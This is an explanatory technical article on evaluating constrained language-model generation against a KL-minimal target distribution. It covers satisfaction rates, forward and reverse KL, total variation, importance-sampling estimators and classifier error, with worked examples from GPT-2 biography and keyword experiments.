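# Measuring how close a constrained text generator comes to its target distribution

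## What is the target distribution, and why can closeness to it not be read off directly?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible text and writes by drawing from those probabilities one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Constrained text generation makes the model's output meet a requirement that it does not meet by itself. The requirement may be that every text contains a given word or parses as valid JSON (a standard data format), or that half of the biographies the model writes are about women. Developers meet it by training the model further, blocking tokens while it writes, or drawing many texts and discarding most of them. Training and blocking often change the model's probabilities more than the requirement makes necessary. For example, a model trained to produce positive reviews may also start to repeat itself. To measure this side effect, researchers compare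 the constrained model with a target distribution, usually the distribution that meets the requirement and otherwise departs from the original model as little as possible.

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, defined the target distribution this way for language models. They worked with GPT-2, a 2019 model whose small version has 117 million parameters. Many of the published side-by-side comparisons come from their paper and from follow-up work in 2021 and 2022 on models of similar size, and their numbers are now out of date. The definition is still in use. Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, pose the same problem for a model with nine billion parameters. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*,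 address its simplest case when they make a model write function calls and database queries.

### Features and constraints

We call the original model the base model and write a(x) for the probability it assigns to a text x. This probability is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Drawing a text from a and computing a(x) for a given text therefore both take little compute.

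A feature φ is a function that scores a text, usually 1 if the text has some property and 0 if not. A feature's moment is its average over a distribution. For a yes/no feature, the moment is the share of texts with the property.

A pointwise constraint applies to every text. The standard example is that each text must contain the word "amazing", which means requiring a moment of exactly 1. Khalifa and colleagues report that the word appears in about one in a thousand texts from GPT-2. A distributional constraint instead sets the share of texts that have some property. When Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia biographies, only 7.4% of the biographies it generated were about women, and they set a target of 50%. No single biography can violate this constraint, because the share is a property of the whole distribution. The two kinds of constraint can be combined, for example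 by requiring all texts to be about sports and half of them to mention a female character.

Newer models still need such corrections. Smith and colleagues had Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT write children's stories opening with "Once upon a time there was a lawyer", and the lawyer was a woman in 18% of them. Their feature is −1 for a male character, 0 for an ambiguous one and 1 for a female one, and they require its average to be 0.

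### The closest distribution that meets the constraints

Constraints alone leave too much open. The lawyer stories would also average 0 if none of them stated the lawyer's gender. A pointwise constraint leaves even more open, since a model can reach 100% by repeating one suitable sentence forever, as Khalifa and colleagues remark. The definition therefore also requires closeness to the base model. Open-ended writing has no reference text to compare with, so the base model is the only standard of fluency, and earlier attempts to train models on a reward alone had often ended in incoherent text.

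The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence supplies the measure of closeness. For a candidate distribution c,

KL(c‖a) = Σ c(x) log [c(x)/a(x)],

where the sum runs over all texts. It is the average, over texts drawn from c, of the log ratio between the two probabilities. It is zero if c and a are identical and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The order of the arguments matters. The target distribution p is the c with the smallest KL(c‖a) among all distributions that meet the constraints. The opposite order, KL(a‖c), would be useless for a pointwise constraint, because every admissible c gives probability zero to texts that the base model does write, and the divergence would be infinite for all candidates alike. There is still some convention in the choice. Smith and colleagues say that they picked KL from many possible notions of distance because it is tractable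 for several classes of generative models.

For pointwise constraints the solution takes two lines. Let b(x) be 1 if x meets all the constraints and 0 if not, and define

P(x) = a(x)b(x), Z = Σ P(x), p(x) = P(x)/Z.

Any admissible c puts all its probability on texts with b(x) = 1, and on those texts a(x) equals Z·p(x). Substituting this into the definition gives KL(c‖a) = KL(c‖p) − log Z. The second term does not depend on c, and the first reaches its minimum of zero when c = p. The target is thus the base model restricted to the acceptable texts and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1, which preserves the relative probabilities of those texts. Any generator that satisfies the constraint must therefore have a KL divergence of at least −log Z from the base model, or about 6.9 nats if the constraint requires a word that occurs in one text out of a thousand.

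For distributional constraints the solution is

P(x) = a(x) exp(λ·φ(x)), p(x) = P(x)/Z,

where λ·φ(x) is a weighted sum of the features, with one weight per constraint, and the weights have the values that make the moments of p come out as required. The argument is the same as before. If m stands for the list of required moments, then every c that meets them satisfies KL(c‖a) = KL(c‖p) + λ·m − log Z, and again only the first term depends on c.

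In the biographies example, which has a single yes/no feature, the exponential multiplies the probability of every biography of a woman by the same factor, e^λ, and then all the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. Raising the share of women from 7.4% to 50% requires a factor of 0.926/0.074, or about 12.5, so λ is about 2.5. The target's KL divergence from the base model is about 0.65 nats, a tenth of the figure for the "amazing" constraint. The relative probabilities among biographies of women don't change, and neither do those among the rest. The target is ideal only with respect to the constraints someone has written down, so if the base model gives women a narrower range of professions than it gives men, the target does too.

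Khalifa and colleagues take the general result from a tutorial, Csiszár and Shields (2004), *Information Theory and Statistics*: as long as at least one distribution meets the constraints, there is exactly one closest to the base model, and it has the exponential form, with an extra factor that removes the forbidden texts where there are any. Mixed constraints need both factors, although in practice Khalifa and colleagues approximate the hard one by a very large weight. The same theorem contains an identity that matters for measurement. For every c that meets the constraints,

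KL(c‖a) = KL(c‖p) + KL(p‖a).

Among generators that meet the constraints exactly, the one closer to the base model is therefore also closer to the target, by the same amount. The identity fails for generators that violate the constraints, such as the base model, which has zero divergence from itself but still needs correcting.

The weights λ rarely come from a formula. They are usually estimated from samples, so a reported distance to a distributional target is a distance to an estimate of that target. Khalifa and colleagues draw a batch of texts from the base model, reweight them for a trial value of λ, and adjust λ until the squared distance between estimated and required moments falls below 0.01. With one feature, this allows an error of up to 0.1, so a target set at 50% could actually be at 41% or 59%. Smith and colleagues solve an equivalent problem from 100,000 samples, and in their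 simulations it usually had no solution once there were more than about 30 simultaneous constraints.

Other training methods lead to targets of the same form, so two papers that both report a divergence from "the target" may have measured against different distributions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to maximize a reward r(x) minus β times its divergence from the base model. In *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) show that this procedure implicitly targets a distribution proportional to a(x) exp(r(x)/β). The developer chooses β, whereas λ has to be solved for, and nothing guarantees that any moment takes a particular value. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (2026) trains models to match feature averages under a similar KL penalty, and the optimum is also an exponential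 reweighting of the base model. Because the method uses a penalty rather than a constraint, the moments generally fall somewhat short of their target values.

### What is easy to compute and what is not

P is an energy-based model, which means it gives each text x a non-negative score P(x) proportional to its target probability p(x). Computing P(x) takes one run of the base model over x and one evaluation of each feature. The ratio P(x)/P(x′) equals p(x)/p(x′) exactly, because the normalizing constant Z cancels.

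The partition function Z is a sum over all texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 texts of 20 tokens, so nobody can compute the sum directly. In the pointwise case, Z is the probability that a text from the base model meets the constraint, so one can estimate it by drawing texts from that model and counting how many meet the constraint, though this may take a great many draws.

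Drawing texts from p is hard for a related reason. Generating text one token at a time requires a probability for each next token. Under p, that probability is the base model's probability multiplied by a correction. The correction is the chance that the text will meet the constraint if it continues with this token, divided by the chance before the token was added. Computing each correction requires a sum over all possible continuations. The design of *disco*, a software library built for this kind of control (Kruszewski, Rozen and Dymetman, 2023), reflects this difficulty. A base model in the library has one function for drawing texts and one for scoring them, but once the user imposes constraints, the library returns an object that can only score.

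Rejection sampling avoids the difficulty and gives exact samples, but it takes a lot of computation. For a pointwise constraint, one draws texts from the base model and discards every one that fails. Khalifa and colleagues drew a million texts from the small GPT-2, which took about 48 hours, and kept the 4,600 that contained "amazing". That is 0.46%, more than four times the frequency the same paper lists for the word, so even this easy Z was not known precisely. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on these exact samples still did not give them a good generator, since the model that did best on held-out texts used the word in only 56% of its own texts.

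Faster hardware and software have since made rejection sampling practical in more cases. Dang and colleagues report about two hours on a single H100 processor for two million samples from their base model, in experiments that mostly use a model of eight billion parameters. That is some fifty times the earlier rate, though the comparison is rough because the texts may differ in length. At this speed they can use rejection sampling as the ground truth in their tests. Distributional targets can also take less computation than is often assumed. For the biographies, one would keep every text about a woman and 8% of the others, or about one draw in seven. Rejection sampling remains impractical for rare or intricate constraints, or for many at once, because the acceptance rate falls towards zero. For a constraint that one text in a million meets, two million draws yield about two usable texts.

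### Three ways to measure the distance

Let π be the generator being evaluated, which may be a fine-tuned model, a constrained decoder or a sampling procedure. Three divergences between π and p appear repeatedly in the literature.

The forward KL divergence, KL(p‖π), is the average of log(p(x)/π(x)) over texts x drawn from the target p. It grows when the generator π gives some texts much less probability than the target does. If the generator gives zero probability to any text that has positive probability under the target, the forward KL is infinite, however closely the two distributions match on other texts.

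The reverse KL divergence, KL(π‖p), is the average of log π(x)/p(x) over texts drawn from the generator π. It grows when the generator produces texts that are improbable under the target p, and it is infinite if the generator can produce any text that has zero probability under p. Omitting texts that are probable under p adds little to the divergence. Go and colleagues connect this to what they saw in training: a model that minimizes the reverse KL avoids regions where p is low and can end up covering only part of the target.

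The total variation distance is half the sum of |p(x) − π(x)| over all texts. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If the distance is 0.1, the frequency of any yes/no property of texts differs between the two distributions by at most ten percentage points. The measure treats omissions and intrusions alike, and errors in the probabilities of rare texts barely change it.

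The three measures can give very different values for the same generator. Suppose a generator matches the target except that it never writes a group of texts that makes up 1% of the target, and it spreads the missing 1% proportionally over the rest. The total variation distance is 0.01 and the reverse KL is about 0.01 nats, but the forward KL is infinite. Now suppose the generator omits nothing but produces forbidden texts 1% of the time, and otherwise keeps the target's proportions. The total variation distance is still 0.01, but the forward KL is now about 0.01 nats and the reverse KL is infinite.

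Tables and plots often include a fourth quantity, KL(π‖a), which measures the generator's divergence from the base model and does not involve the target. Khalifa and colleagues call it the reverse KL divergence from the original GPT-2, so a reader who skims may mistake it for the reverse KL from the target.

None of the three target divergences can be calculated directly, because each involves a sum over all texts and p(x), which is known only up to the factor Z. The forward KL would also require texts drawn from p.

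Importance sampling is the standard remedy. It draws texts from a distribution q that can be sampled, called the proposal, and gives each text the weight P(x)/q(x) to correct for q producing some texts too often and others too rarely. The expected weight under q equals Z, because summing q(x) · P(x)/q(x) over all texts gives the sum of P(x). The weighted average of any quantity, divided by the average weight, approaches the average of that quantity under p as the number of draws grows. If the proposal is the base model and the constraint is that the text contains "amazing", the weights are 1 for texts with the word and 0 for the others, so the average weight is the share of texts that contain it. The proposal must be able to produce every text that has positive probability under the target, and the method works well only if q is not too different from p. Applying the same reweighting to log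 p(x)/π(x) gives an estimate of the forward KL.

### An example small enough to check by hand

With real models, all these quantities are estimates, and it is hard to tell an error in the estimate from a property of the generator. A toy case, such as the one Dang and colleagues use, avoids this problem. Its "texts" are the eight strings of three bits, the base model gives each a probability of 1/8, and the constraint is that the string contains exactly one 1. Only 001, 010 and 100 qualify. Each of them has the score P(x) = 1/8 and all others have the score 0, so Z = 3/8 and the target gives each of the three a probability of 1/3.

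Three generators will stand in for real systems. The first is the unmodified base model. The second is a masked decoder, which writes from left to right, blocks any bit that would make a valid string impossible, and rescales the probabilities of the remaining bits. It always meets the constraint, but it writes 100 half the time because the rescaling doesn't depend on how many valid strings each bit can lead to. The third always writes 001.

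| String | Base model a | Score P | Target p | Masked decoder | Always 001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 010 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 100 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Each of the other five | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum over all eight | 1 | 3/8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A real model has behaved like the generator that always writes 001. In one of the GPT-2 experiments, Khalifa and colleagues required every text to be "very positive" according to a classifier. The goal was to write texts in proportion to P(x), but for comparison they also trained a model to maximize the average of P(x). All 10,000 texts sampled from that model were the same sentence, a thank-you to supporters of journalism.

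## What do constraint satisfaction rates show, and what do they leave open?

The simplest measurement of a constrained generator π is the average of a feature φ over N texts sampled from it. This average requires neither the target distribution nor any probabilities. It estimates the moment of φ under π, which is also called the satisfaction rate when φ is a yes/no feature.

If the true share is s, an estimate from N texts has a standard error of √(s(1 − s)/N). With 1,000 texts and a share of 50%, that is √(0.25/1000), or about 0.016, so roughly 95% of estimates fall within 3.1 percentage points of the true share. Halving the error takes four times as many texts.

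The formula is unreliable close to 100%. If all 1,000 texts meet the constraint, it gives an error of zero, but a generator that violates the constraint in 0.3% of its texts would produce 1,000 texts with no violations about one time in twenty. The difference between 99.7% and 100% is small for most purposes, but it matters for the reverse KL, which is infinite if the generator can violate a pointwise constraint at all.

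A rate also depends on how the texts are sampled. Khalifa and colleagues measured the 7.4% share of women on 20,480 biographies, so its standard error is about 0.2 points. They drew these biographies with top-p sampling, which at each step keeps only the most likely tokens, here those that together make up 90% of the probability. The 7.4% therefore estimates the share of women under a truncated version of the base model. For their KL estimates they sampled without truncation, so a rate and a divergence in the same paper can refer to slightly different distributions.

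### The moment requested, the moment fitted and the moment reached

Under a distributional constraint, "the moment" can mean any of three values. The first is the value the developer requests, such as 50% women. The second is the fitted target's value, which depends on the weight λ found in fitting. The third is the value the trained generator reaches. If a paper reports only the requested and final values, readers cannot tell how much of the gap between them arose in fitting λ and how much in training.

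To fit λ, Khalifa and colleagues draw 20,000 texts from the base model and give each text x the weight w(x) = exp(λ·φ(x)), which is the importance weight P(x)/a(x). The estimated moment of the target is then

μ(λ) = Σ w(x)φ(x) / Σ w(x),

where both sums run over the 20,000 texts. This form of importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights, is called self-normalized. The texts stay fixed while λ changes, so μ is an explicit function of λ, and gradient descent can move λ until μ(λ) comes near the requested value.

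Suppose 1,480 of the 20,000 biographies (7.4%) are about women. Each of these biographies gets weight e^λ, and each of the other 18,520 gets weight 1. The estimated share of women is 7.4% at λ = 0, 18% at λ = 1, 37% at λ = 2 and 50% at λ = 2.53.

But the search ends earlier than that, because Khalifa and colleagues stop it at a squared distance of 0.01, which lets a single moment miss its target by up to 0.1. A search that starts from λ = 0 would stop at about λ = 2.12, where the share of women passes 40%. Using a limited number of texts adds a standard error of only 0.7 points, so nearly all the imprecision comes from the stopping rule. A stricter rule would have taken only a few more steps, and the weights are trivial to compute.

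The *disco* library of Kruszewski and colleagues fits λ by minimizing the KL divergence from the ideal target to the fitted one. The gradient of this divergence is the fitted moment minus the requested moment, so the search converges only where the two are equal. Even so, the trained generator can end far from the requested moments. Kruszewski and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter chatbot towards an outgoing personality, requesting an average classifier score of 0.8 on each of four traits. The averages rose from 0.59 to 0.64, 0.42 to 0.56, 0.55 to 0.69, and 0.48 to 0.56, which closed less than 60% of the gap to 0.8 on every trait.

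### The biography experiments

In 2020, Khalifa and colleagues reported six experiments that tested distributional constraints on a GPT-2 model they had fine-tuned on biographies. Four of the experiments were hybrid, requiring every biography to be about someone in a given profession and half to be about women.

| Experiment | Feature | Requested | Base model | Trained generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
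| One constraint | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
| Four professions | Art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| | Science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| | Business and politics | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| | Sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |
| Hybrid, sports | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 31.9% |
| | Sports | 100% | 17.5% | 92.9% |
| Hybrid, art | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.6% |
| | Art | 100% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| Hybrid, business | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 37.7% |
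| | Business and politics | 100% | 10.1% | 82.4% |
| Hybrid, science | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 28.8% |
| | Science | 100% | 1.2% | 74.7% |

All the moments moved in the right direction, most of them by a lot. In the first experiment the generator ended 13 points short of the request. If the fitted target was at 40%, training missed it by only about three points, and if the fitted target was at 60%, training missed it by 23. (The running text of the paper has 35.6% instead of 36.7%. The difference is about one standard error for a sample of 2,048 texts, the size used for the regular evaluations during training.)

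The result for science in the second experiment is easier to interpret. The stopping rule applies to the sum of the squared errors over all four professions, so even if all of the allowed error were in science, the fitted target would have about 30% scientists. The generator reached 20.1%, so at least about ten points of the shortfall arose in training, apart from some sampling error in the fit. For art, the shortfall of 8.4 points could have come from either the fit or the training.

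In all four hybrid experiments, the share of women ended between 28.8% and 37.7%, which doesn't support Khalifa and colleagues' claim that each feature increased by just the right amount to reach the requested values. The experiment on scientists did worst on both features and was also the hardest to fit. If gender and profession were independent in the base model, only about 18 of 20,000 biographies would be about women in science, and these 18 would have to make up half the weight of the fitted target. Chance variation in so small a number would alone shift the target's true share of women by about six points.

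Separate rates also don't show how often the properties occur together. With 28.8% women and 74.7% scientists, the share of women scientists could be anywhere from 3.5% to 28.8%, whereas the request implies 50%. The randomly selected biographies printed in the paper include several women scientists, so the lowest values are unlikely, but finding the actual share would require counting the biographies that have both properties.

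### What a rate establishes under a pointwise constraint

In the three-bit example, the masked decoder and the generator that always writes 001 both have a satisfaction rate of 100%. The masked decoder is fairly close to the target, but the other generator omits two thirds of it, so its forward KL is infinite. Models trained only to maximize a reward can similarly collapse onto one or a few sentences.

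A generator can also meet a constraint in a way its designers did not intend. In *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting*, Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2022) trained a small translation model to render English number words as digits, so that "two" becomes "2" in the French text. The original model did this for 0.6% of sentences. Reinforcement learning on the constraint alone raised the rate, but the model achieved this by appending all the digits to the end of each translation, and quality collapsed. Training towards the target distribution brought the rate to about 70% with almost no loss of quality.

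A low rate, by contrast, does prove something. Let s be the probability that a text from the generator meets the constraint, and let π₊ be the generator after one discards every text that fails, so that π₊(x) = π(x)/s for acceptable texts. The target gives positive probability only to acceptable texts, and for those

log [p(x)/π(x)] = log [p(x)/π₊(x)] − log s.

Averaging over texts from the target gives

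KL(p‖π) = KL(p‖π₊) − log s.

A KL divergence is never negative, so the forward KL is at least −log s, where s is the satisfaction rate. This minimum is 0.69 nats for a rate of 50%, 0.11 for 90% and 0.01 for 99%. The base model attains it, because discarding the outputs that violate the constraint leaves the target distribution. Some published pairs of satisfaction rate and forward KL fall below this bound, so either an estimate is wrong or the two numbers refer to different ways of sampling.

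The equation comes from *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024), which uses it to design a method that trains a model towards the target, then discards any text that fails the constraint. Discarding removes the term −log s and leaves KL(p‖π₊), the distortion among the acceptable texts. The paper repeats the "amazing" test on Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter Google model that uses the word in 0.23% of its 30-token texts. Training raised the rate to 41.6% and so lowered the bound from 6.1 nats to 0.9.

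A rerun of the same test on GPT-2 by Kruszewski and colleagues shows how large the remaining distortion can be. Their best model used the word in 57% of its texts and had an estimated forward KL of 1.47 nats. The 57% rate accounts for 0.56 nats of this, so about 0.91 nats come from wrong proportions among the texts that do contain the word. Discarding the texts without the word would raise the rate to 100% but leave a forward KL of about 0.91 nats. Kruszewski and colleagues instead used a sampling method that also rejects texts the model produces too often relative to the target. It kept only 10% of the texts and reached a rate of 100% with a forward KL of 0.08 nats. Both methods would therefore give perfect rates, but their divergences from the target would differ by a factor of eleven.

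They also varied the batch size (the number of texts per training step) while keeping the total number of texts constant. Small batches gave quite good rates but very large divergences. The rate alone would have given little reason to prefer the larger batches.

Prompting can also raise the rate while distorting the distribution. When Kim and colleagues prompted Gemma-2B to include "amazing", the rate rose without any training, but the texts that passed the filter were far from the target distribution. The word tended to appear near the beginning, whereas in exact samples from the target it appears almost evenly throughout the text.

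For a distributional constraint, a similar bound holds but is much weaker. If the fitted target has a share m and the generator a share s, then

KL(p‖π) ≥ m log(m/s) + (1 − m) log[(1 − m)/(1 − s)],

because sorting all texts into two groups cannot increase a KL divergence. With m = 1 this is −log s again. For the biographies, the base model's 7.4% against a target of 50% gives 0.65 nats, which is also its actual divergence. The trained generator's 36.7% gives only 0.04 nats. Its real divergence could be anything above that, including more than the base model's.

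### Does a perfect rate require moving away from the target?

Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on 4,100 of the 4,600 "amazing" texts from their rejection sampling and held back the other 500 for validation. Because the texts come from the target itself, the validation loss, which is the average of −log π(x) over the held-out texts, estimates the forward KL plus a constant. The model with the lowest loss is therefore the closest to the target, up to the sampling error of 500 texts, yet it used the word "amazing" in only 56% of its own texts.

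Further training past that point raised both the rate and the validation loss, which means that the model was memorizing its training texts. In the equation above, going from 56% to 100% can lower the term −log s by at most 0.58 nats. Since the loss rose, the distortion among acceptable texts must have grown by more than −log s fell.

The paper takes this as a hint that some constraints are hard to impose strictly without moving far from the original model. The experiment is weak evidence for such a general claim, since it covers one word and 4,100 short texts, and a larger training set would have delayed the memorization. Filtering also avoids this difficulty, because discarding the failed outputs of the 56% model gives both a perfect rate and a lower forward KL. The experiment does establish that among versions of a single model, the one with the higher rate can be further from the target.

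### Errors in the feature itself

Checking whether a text contains "amazing" is easy, although a plain string search also accepts "amazingly". Most features of interest are less exact. In the biography experiments, a text counts as about a woman if enough of its pronouns are female, and word lists determine the profession. The science list includes "student", and the business and politics list includes "queen" and "officer". For sentiment, Khalifa and colleagues used a classifier built on GPT-2.

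Such errors don't matter when we measure closeness to a target defined by the same feature, because that target is defined by the feature's output, but they do matter if we take the rate as the share of biographies that are actually about women. Kim and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, which can guarantee only that every text passes the filter.

The size of the error follows from two properties of the classifier: its sensitivity, the share of true cases it accepts, and its specificity, the share of false cases it rejects. If θ is the true share, then

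measured rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If θ is the true share of texts with the property, the measured rate is 0.3 + 0.6θ, which is too high when θ is below 75% and too low when it is above. A generator that truly reached 50% women would be measured at 60%, and one measured at 50% would really be at 33%. Under a pointwise constraint, a generator whose texts all have the property would score only 90%. A measured 100% would then suggest that the generator disproportionately produces texts the classifier recognizes easily.

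Solving the equation for θ gives a correction known in medical screening since 1978. It requires estimates of sensitivity and specificity from texts that people have labeled, and those labels limit its precision. With 100 labeled texts of each kind and a measured rate of 50%, the variance formula of Lee and colleagues gives a 95% interval of about ±10 points, however many texts one draws from the generator. That is more than three times the ±3.1 points that 1,000 texts would give with a perfect classifier.

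These errors occur with recent models too. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. The uncorrected win rates were biased for all six chatbots tested, and the correction brought the bias close to zero. They found the same pattern with Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 as judges. None of the seven judges they examined, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough on this task for the corrected estimate to beat one based on the same number of human labels alone.

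The correction assumes that the classifier makes errors at the same rate on the labeled texts as on the generator's texts. This is doubtful for a generator trained to satisfy the classifier, because the training rewards texts that the classifier wrongly accepts. It is safer to label a sample of the trained generator's output.

When a property is rare, even a very specific classifier can produce many false positives relative to the true cases it finds. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) considers a property that one item in a thousand has. If a model finds 90% of the true cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, about half of the items it flags are false positives. If such a classifier defines a pointwise constraint, and one base-model text in a thousand has the property, about half of the target distribution consists of texts without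 it, and a generator that matches this target perfectly will produce such texts at the same rate.

Low sensitivity causes the opposite problem when the classifier looks for violations. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a language model that checked the conversations of automated transaction agents and found only about a fifth of the defects. At that sensitivity, a reported defect rate of 10% corresponds to a true rate of 29% to 56%, depending on the specificity. If the checker reports no defects, the correction cannot recover the true rate, so human labels are the only way to measure it.

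## How is the forward KL divergence from the target estimated by importance sampling?

A satisfaction rate gives only a lower bound on the forward KL divergence. Importance sampling estimates the divergence itself, using texts drawn from a proposal q. Khalifa and colleagues derive the estimate, and Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues repeat the derivation for their own experiments in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022).

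The starting point is that the average importance weight equals Z. With E_q for an average over texts drawn from q,

Z = E_q[P(x)/q(x)].

In the divergence, P(x)/Z then takes the place of p(x) inside the logarithm:

KL(p‖π) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/π(x)]

= Σ p(x) log [P(x)/(Z·π(x))]

= −log Z + Σ p(x) log [P(x)/π(x)].

The constant log Z comes out of the sum because the probabilities p(x) add up to 1. What remains is still an average over the target. Replacing p(x) by P(x)/Z, then multiplying and dividing each term by q(x), turns it into an average over texts from q:

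KL(p‖π) = −log Z + (1/Z) · E_q[(P(x)/q(x)) · log (P(x)/π(x))].

Everything inside the brackets can be computed for any given text. The equation is exact for any proposal that gives nonzero probability to every text the target can produce. Forbidden texts have P(x) = 0, so they contribute zero to both averages. Giving them probability still increases a generator's divergence, because it leaves less probability for the acceptable texts.

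### The procedure

1. Draw N texts x₁, …, x_N from the proposal q.
2. Score each text three times: P(x) from the base model and the features, q(x) from the proposal, and π(x) from the generator under evaluation.
3. Compute the importance weights wᵢ = P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ). Their average, Ẑ, is the estimate of Z.
4. Plug everything in. The estimated divergence is −log Ẑ + (1/(N·Ẑ)) · Σ wᵢ log [P(xᵢ)/π(xᵢ)].

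In step 1, q(x) must be the probability with which the sampler actually produces x. The weights are wrong if the text is sampled with top-p truncation but scored with the full model. Steps 2 and 3 need logarithms because a text of 40 tokens, at about three nats per token, has a probability near 10^−52, which is too small for a 32-bit floating-point number. The difference log P(x) − log q(x) is usually of moderate size.

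The texts and weights don't depend on π, so one sample is enough to evaluate any number of generators. The term −log Ẑ is also the same for any two generators evaluated on the same texts, so Z doesn't affect which is closer.

### The three-bit example by hand

In the earlier example of the eight three-bit strings, only 001, 010 and 100 are acceptable. With the base model as the proposal, q(x) is 1/8 for every string, and the estimate uses the following quantities.

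| String | Weight P/q | log(P/π), base model | log(P/π), masked decoder | log(P/π), always 001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1 | 0 | −0.693 | −2.079 |
| 010 | 1 | 0 | −0.693 | infinite |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | −1.386 | infinite |
| Each of the other five | 0 | drops out | drops out | drops out |

The average weight over all eight strings is 3/8, so −log Z = 0.981. For the base model, the logarithms are all zero, so the forward KL is 0.981 nats. For the masked decoder, the weighted average of the logarithms is (−0.693 − 0.693 − 1.386)/3 = −0.924, so the forward KL is 0.981 − 0.924 = 0.057 nats. For the generator that always writes 001, two of the logarithms are infinite, so the forward KL is infinite.

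These answers are exact because the calculation covers all eight strings, but a real run uses only a sample. Suppose ten draws from the base model contain 001 once, 010 once, 100 twice and six forbidden strings. Then Ẑ is 0.4, −log Ẑ is 0.916, and the weighted average for the masked decoder is −1.040, which add up to an estimate of −0.12 nats. The estimate can be negative even though the true KL divergence cannot, so a small negative value in a log file is not by itself a sign of a bug.

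Using a different proposal changes the weights but not the quantities being estimated. If the masked decoder is the proposal, the weights are 1/2 for 001 and 010 and 1/4 for 100, and their average is still 1/4 · 1/2 + 1/4 · 1/2 + 1/2 · 1/4 = 3/8. The masked decoder never draws a forbidden string. With ten draws, the standard error of Ẑ is 0.04, compared with 0.15 when the base model is the proposal.

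### Which parts of the estimate are unbiased

Ẑ is an unbiased estimate of Z for any number of texts, because each weight has expected value Z. Khalifa and colleagues say that Ẑ and its average over training are unbiased, but they rightly don't say this about the divergence estimate.

The logarithm curves downwards, so an overestimate of Z raises log Ẑ by less than an equally large underestimate lowers it. This makes −log Ẑ too high on average, with a bias of roughly half the relative variance of Ẑ. For a rare pointwise constraint and the base model as proposal, the bias is about 1/(2h), where h is the expected number of texts in the sample that meet the constraint. If the constraint requires a word that occurs in one text out of a thousand, a sample of ten thousand texts gives h = 10 and a bias of about 0.05 nats. This is smaller than the random error, which is about 1/√h, or 0.32 nats.

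The second term is also biased in general, because dividing one unbiased estimate by another does not usually give an unbiased result. The direction of the bias depends on the weights and on the generator. In the special case just described, the division adds no bias. The weights are 0 or 1, so the term is the average of log [P(x)/π(x)] over the texts that passed the filter, which are exact draws from the target.

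The estimate is unbiased if Z is known exactly. Otherwise, provided the weights are not too uneven, its bias shrinks in proportion to 1/N and its random error in proportion to 1/√N. Bias is therefore a minor concern with one large sample. It matters more when estimates from many small samples are averaged, because averaging reduces the random error but not the bias. This problem arises with models that take a prompt.

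### A free check from the base model

Under a pointwise constraint, P(x)/a(x) is 1 for every acceptable text. If we set π = a in the formula, all the logarithms in the second term are zero, and

KL(p‖a) = −log Z.

Z is here the rate at which the base model satisfies the constraint, so we can estimate that model's forward KL, −log Z, by sampling texts from it and counting how many satisfy the constraint, without importance weights. If 1% do, the forward KL is 4.6 nats, and an evaluation script that reports a value far from 4.6 for the base model has a bug.

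The check is useful only if the script's proposal is not the base model. With q = a, the script counts the acceptable texts and takes the logarithm, so the two numbers agree by construction. With a trained generator as the proposal, the two numbers come from different texts and different weights. A disagreement larger than the sampling error then means that the code is wrong, that the proposal misses part of the target, or that the satisfaction rate was computed on truncated samples.

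The count needs enough successes, because its error in nats is again about 1/√h for h successes. The 4,600 "amazing" texts from the rejection sampling of Khalifa and colleagues give −log Z = 5.38 with an error of about 0.015. The lower frequency they list for the word would give 6.91. This gap of 1.5 nats is as large as the entire forward KL that Kruszewski and colleagues report for their best fine-tuned model on this task. The conversion also works in reverse for published base-model values, so the 6.02 nats in the table of Korbak and colleagues correspond to a rate of 0.24%.

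For distributional constraints the identity has an extra term, KL(p‖a) = λ·m − log Z, where m is the list of the target's moments. In the biographies example λ is 2.53, the moment is 0.5 and Z is 1.85, which gives 1.26 − 0.62 = 0.65 nats, as before. Here Z is larger than 1 and is not a rate. Its size depends on the scale of P. Doubling every score P(x) doubles Z but leaves the target and all the divergences unchanged.

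### Total variation from the same texts

The weighted texts also yield the total variation distance, written TV here. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) once more gives

TV(p, π) = ½ Σ |p(x) − π(x)| = ½ E_q |π(x)/q(x) − P(x)/(Z·q(x))|.

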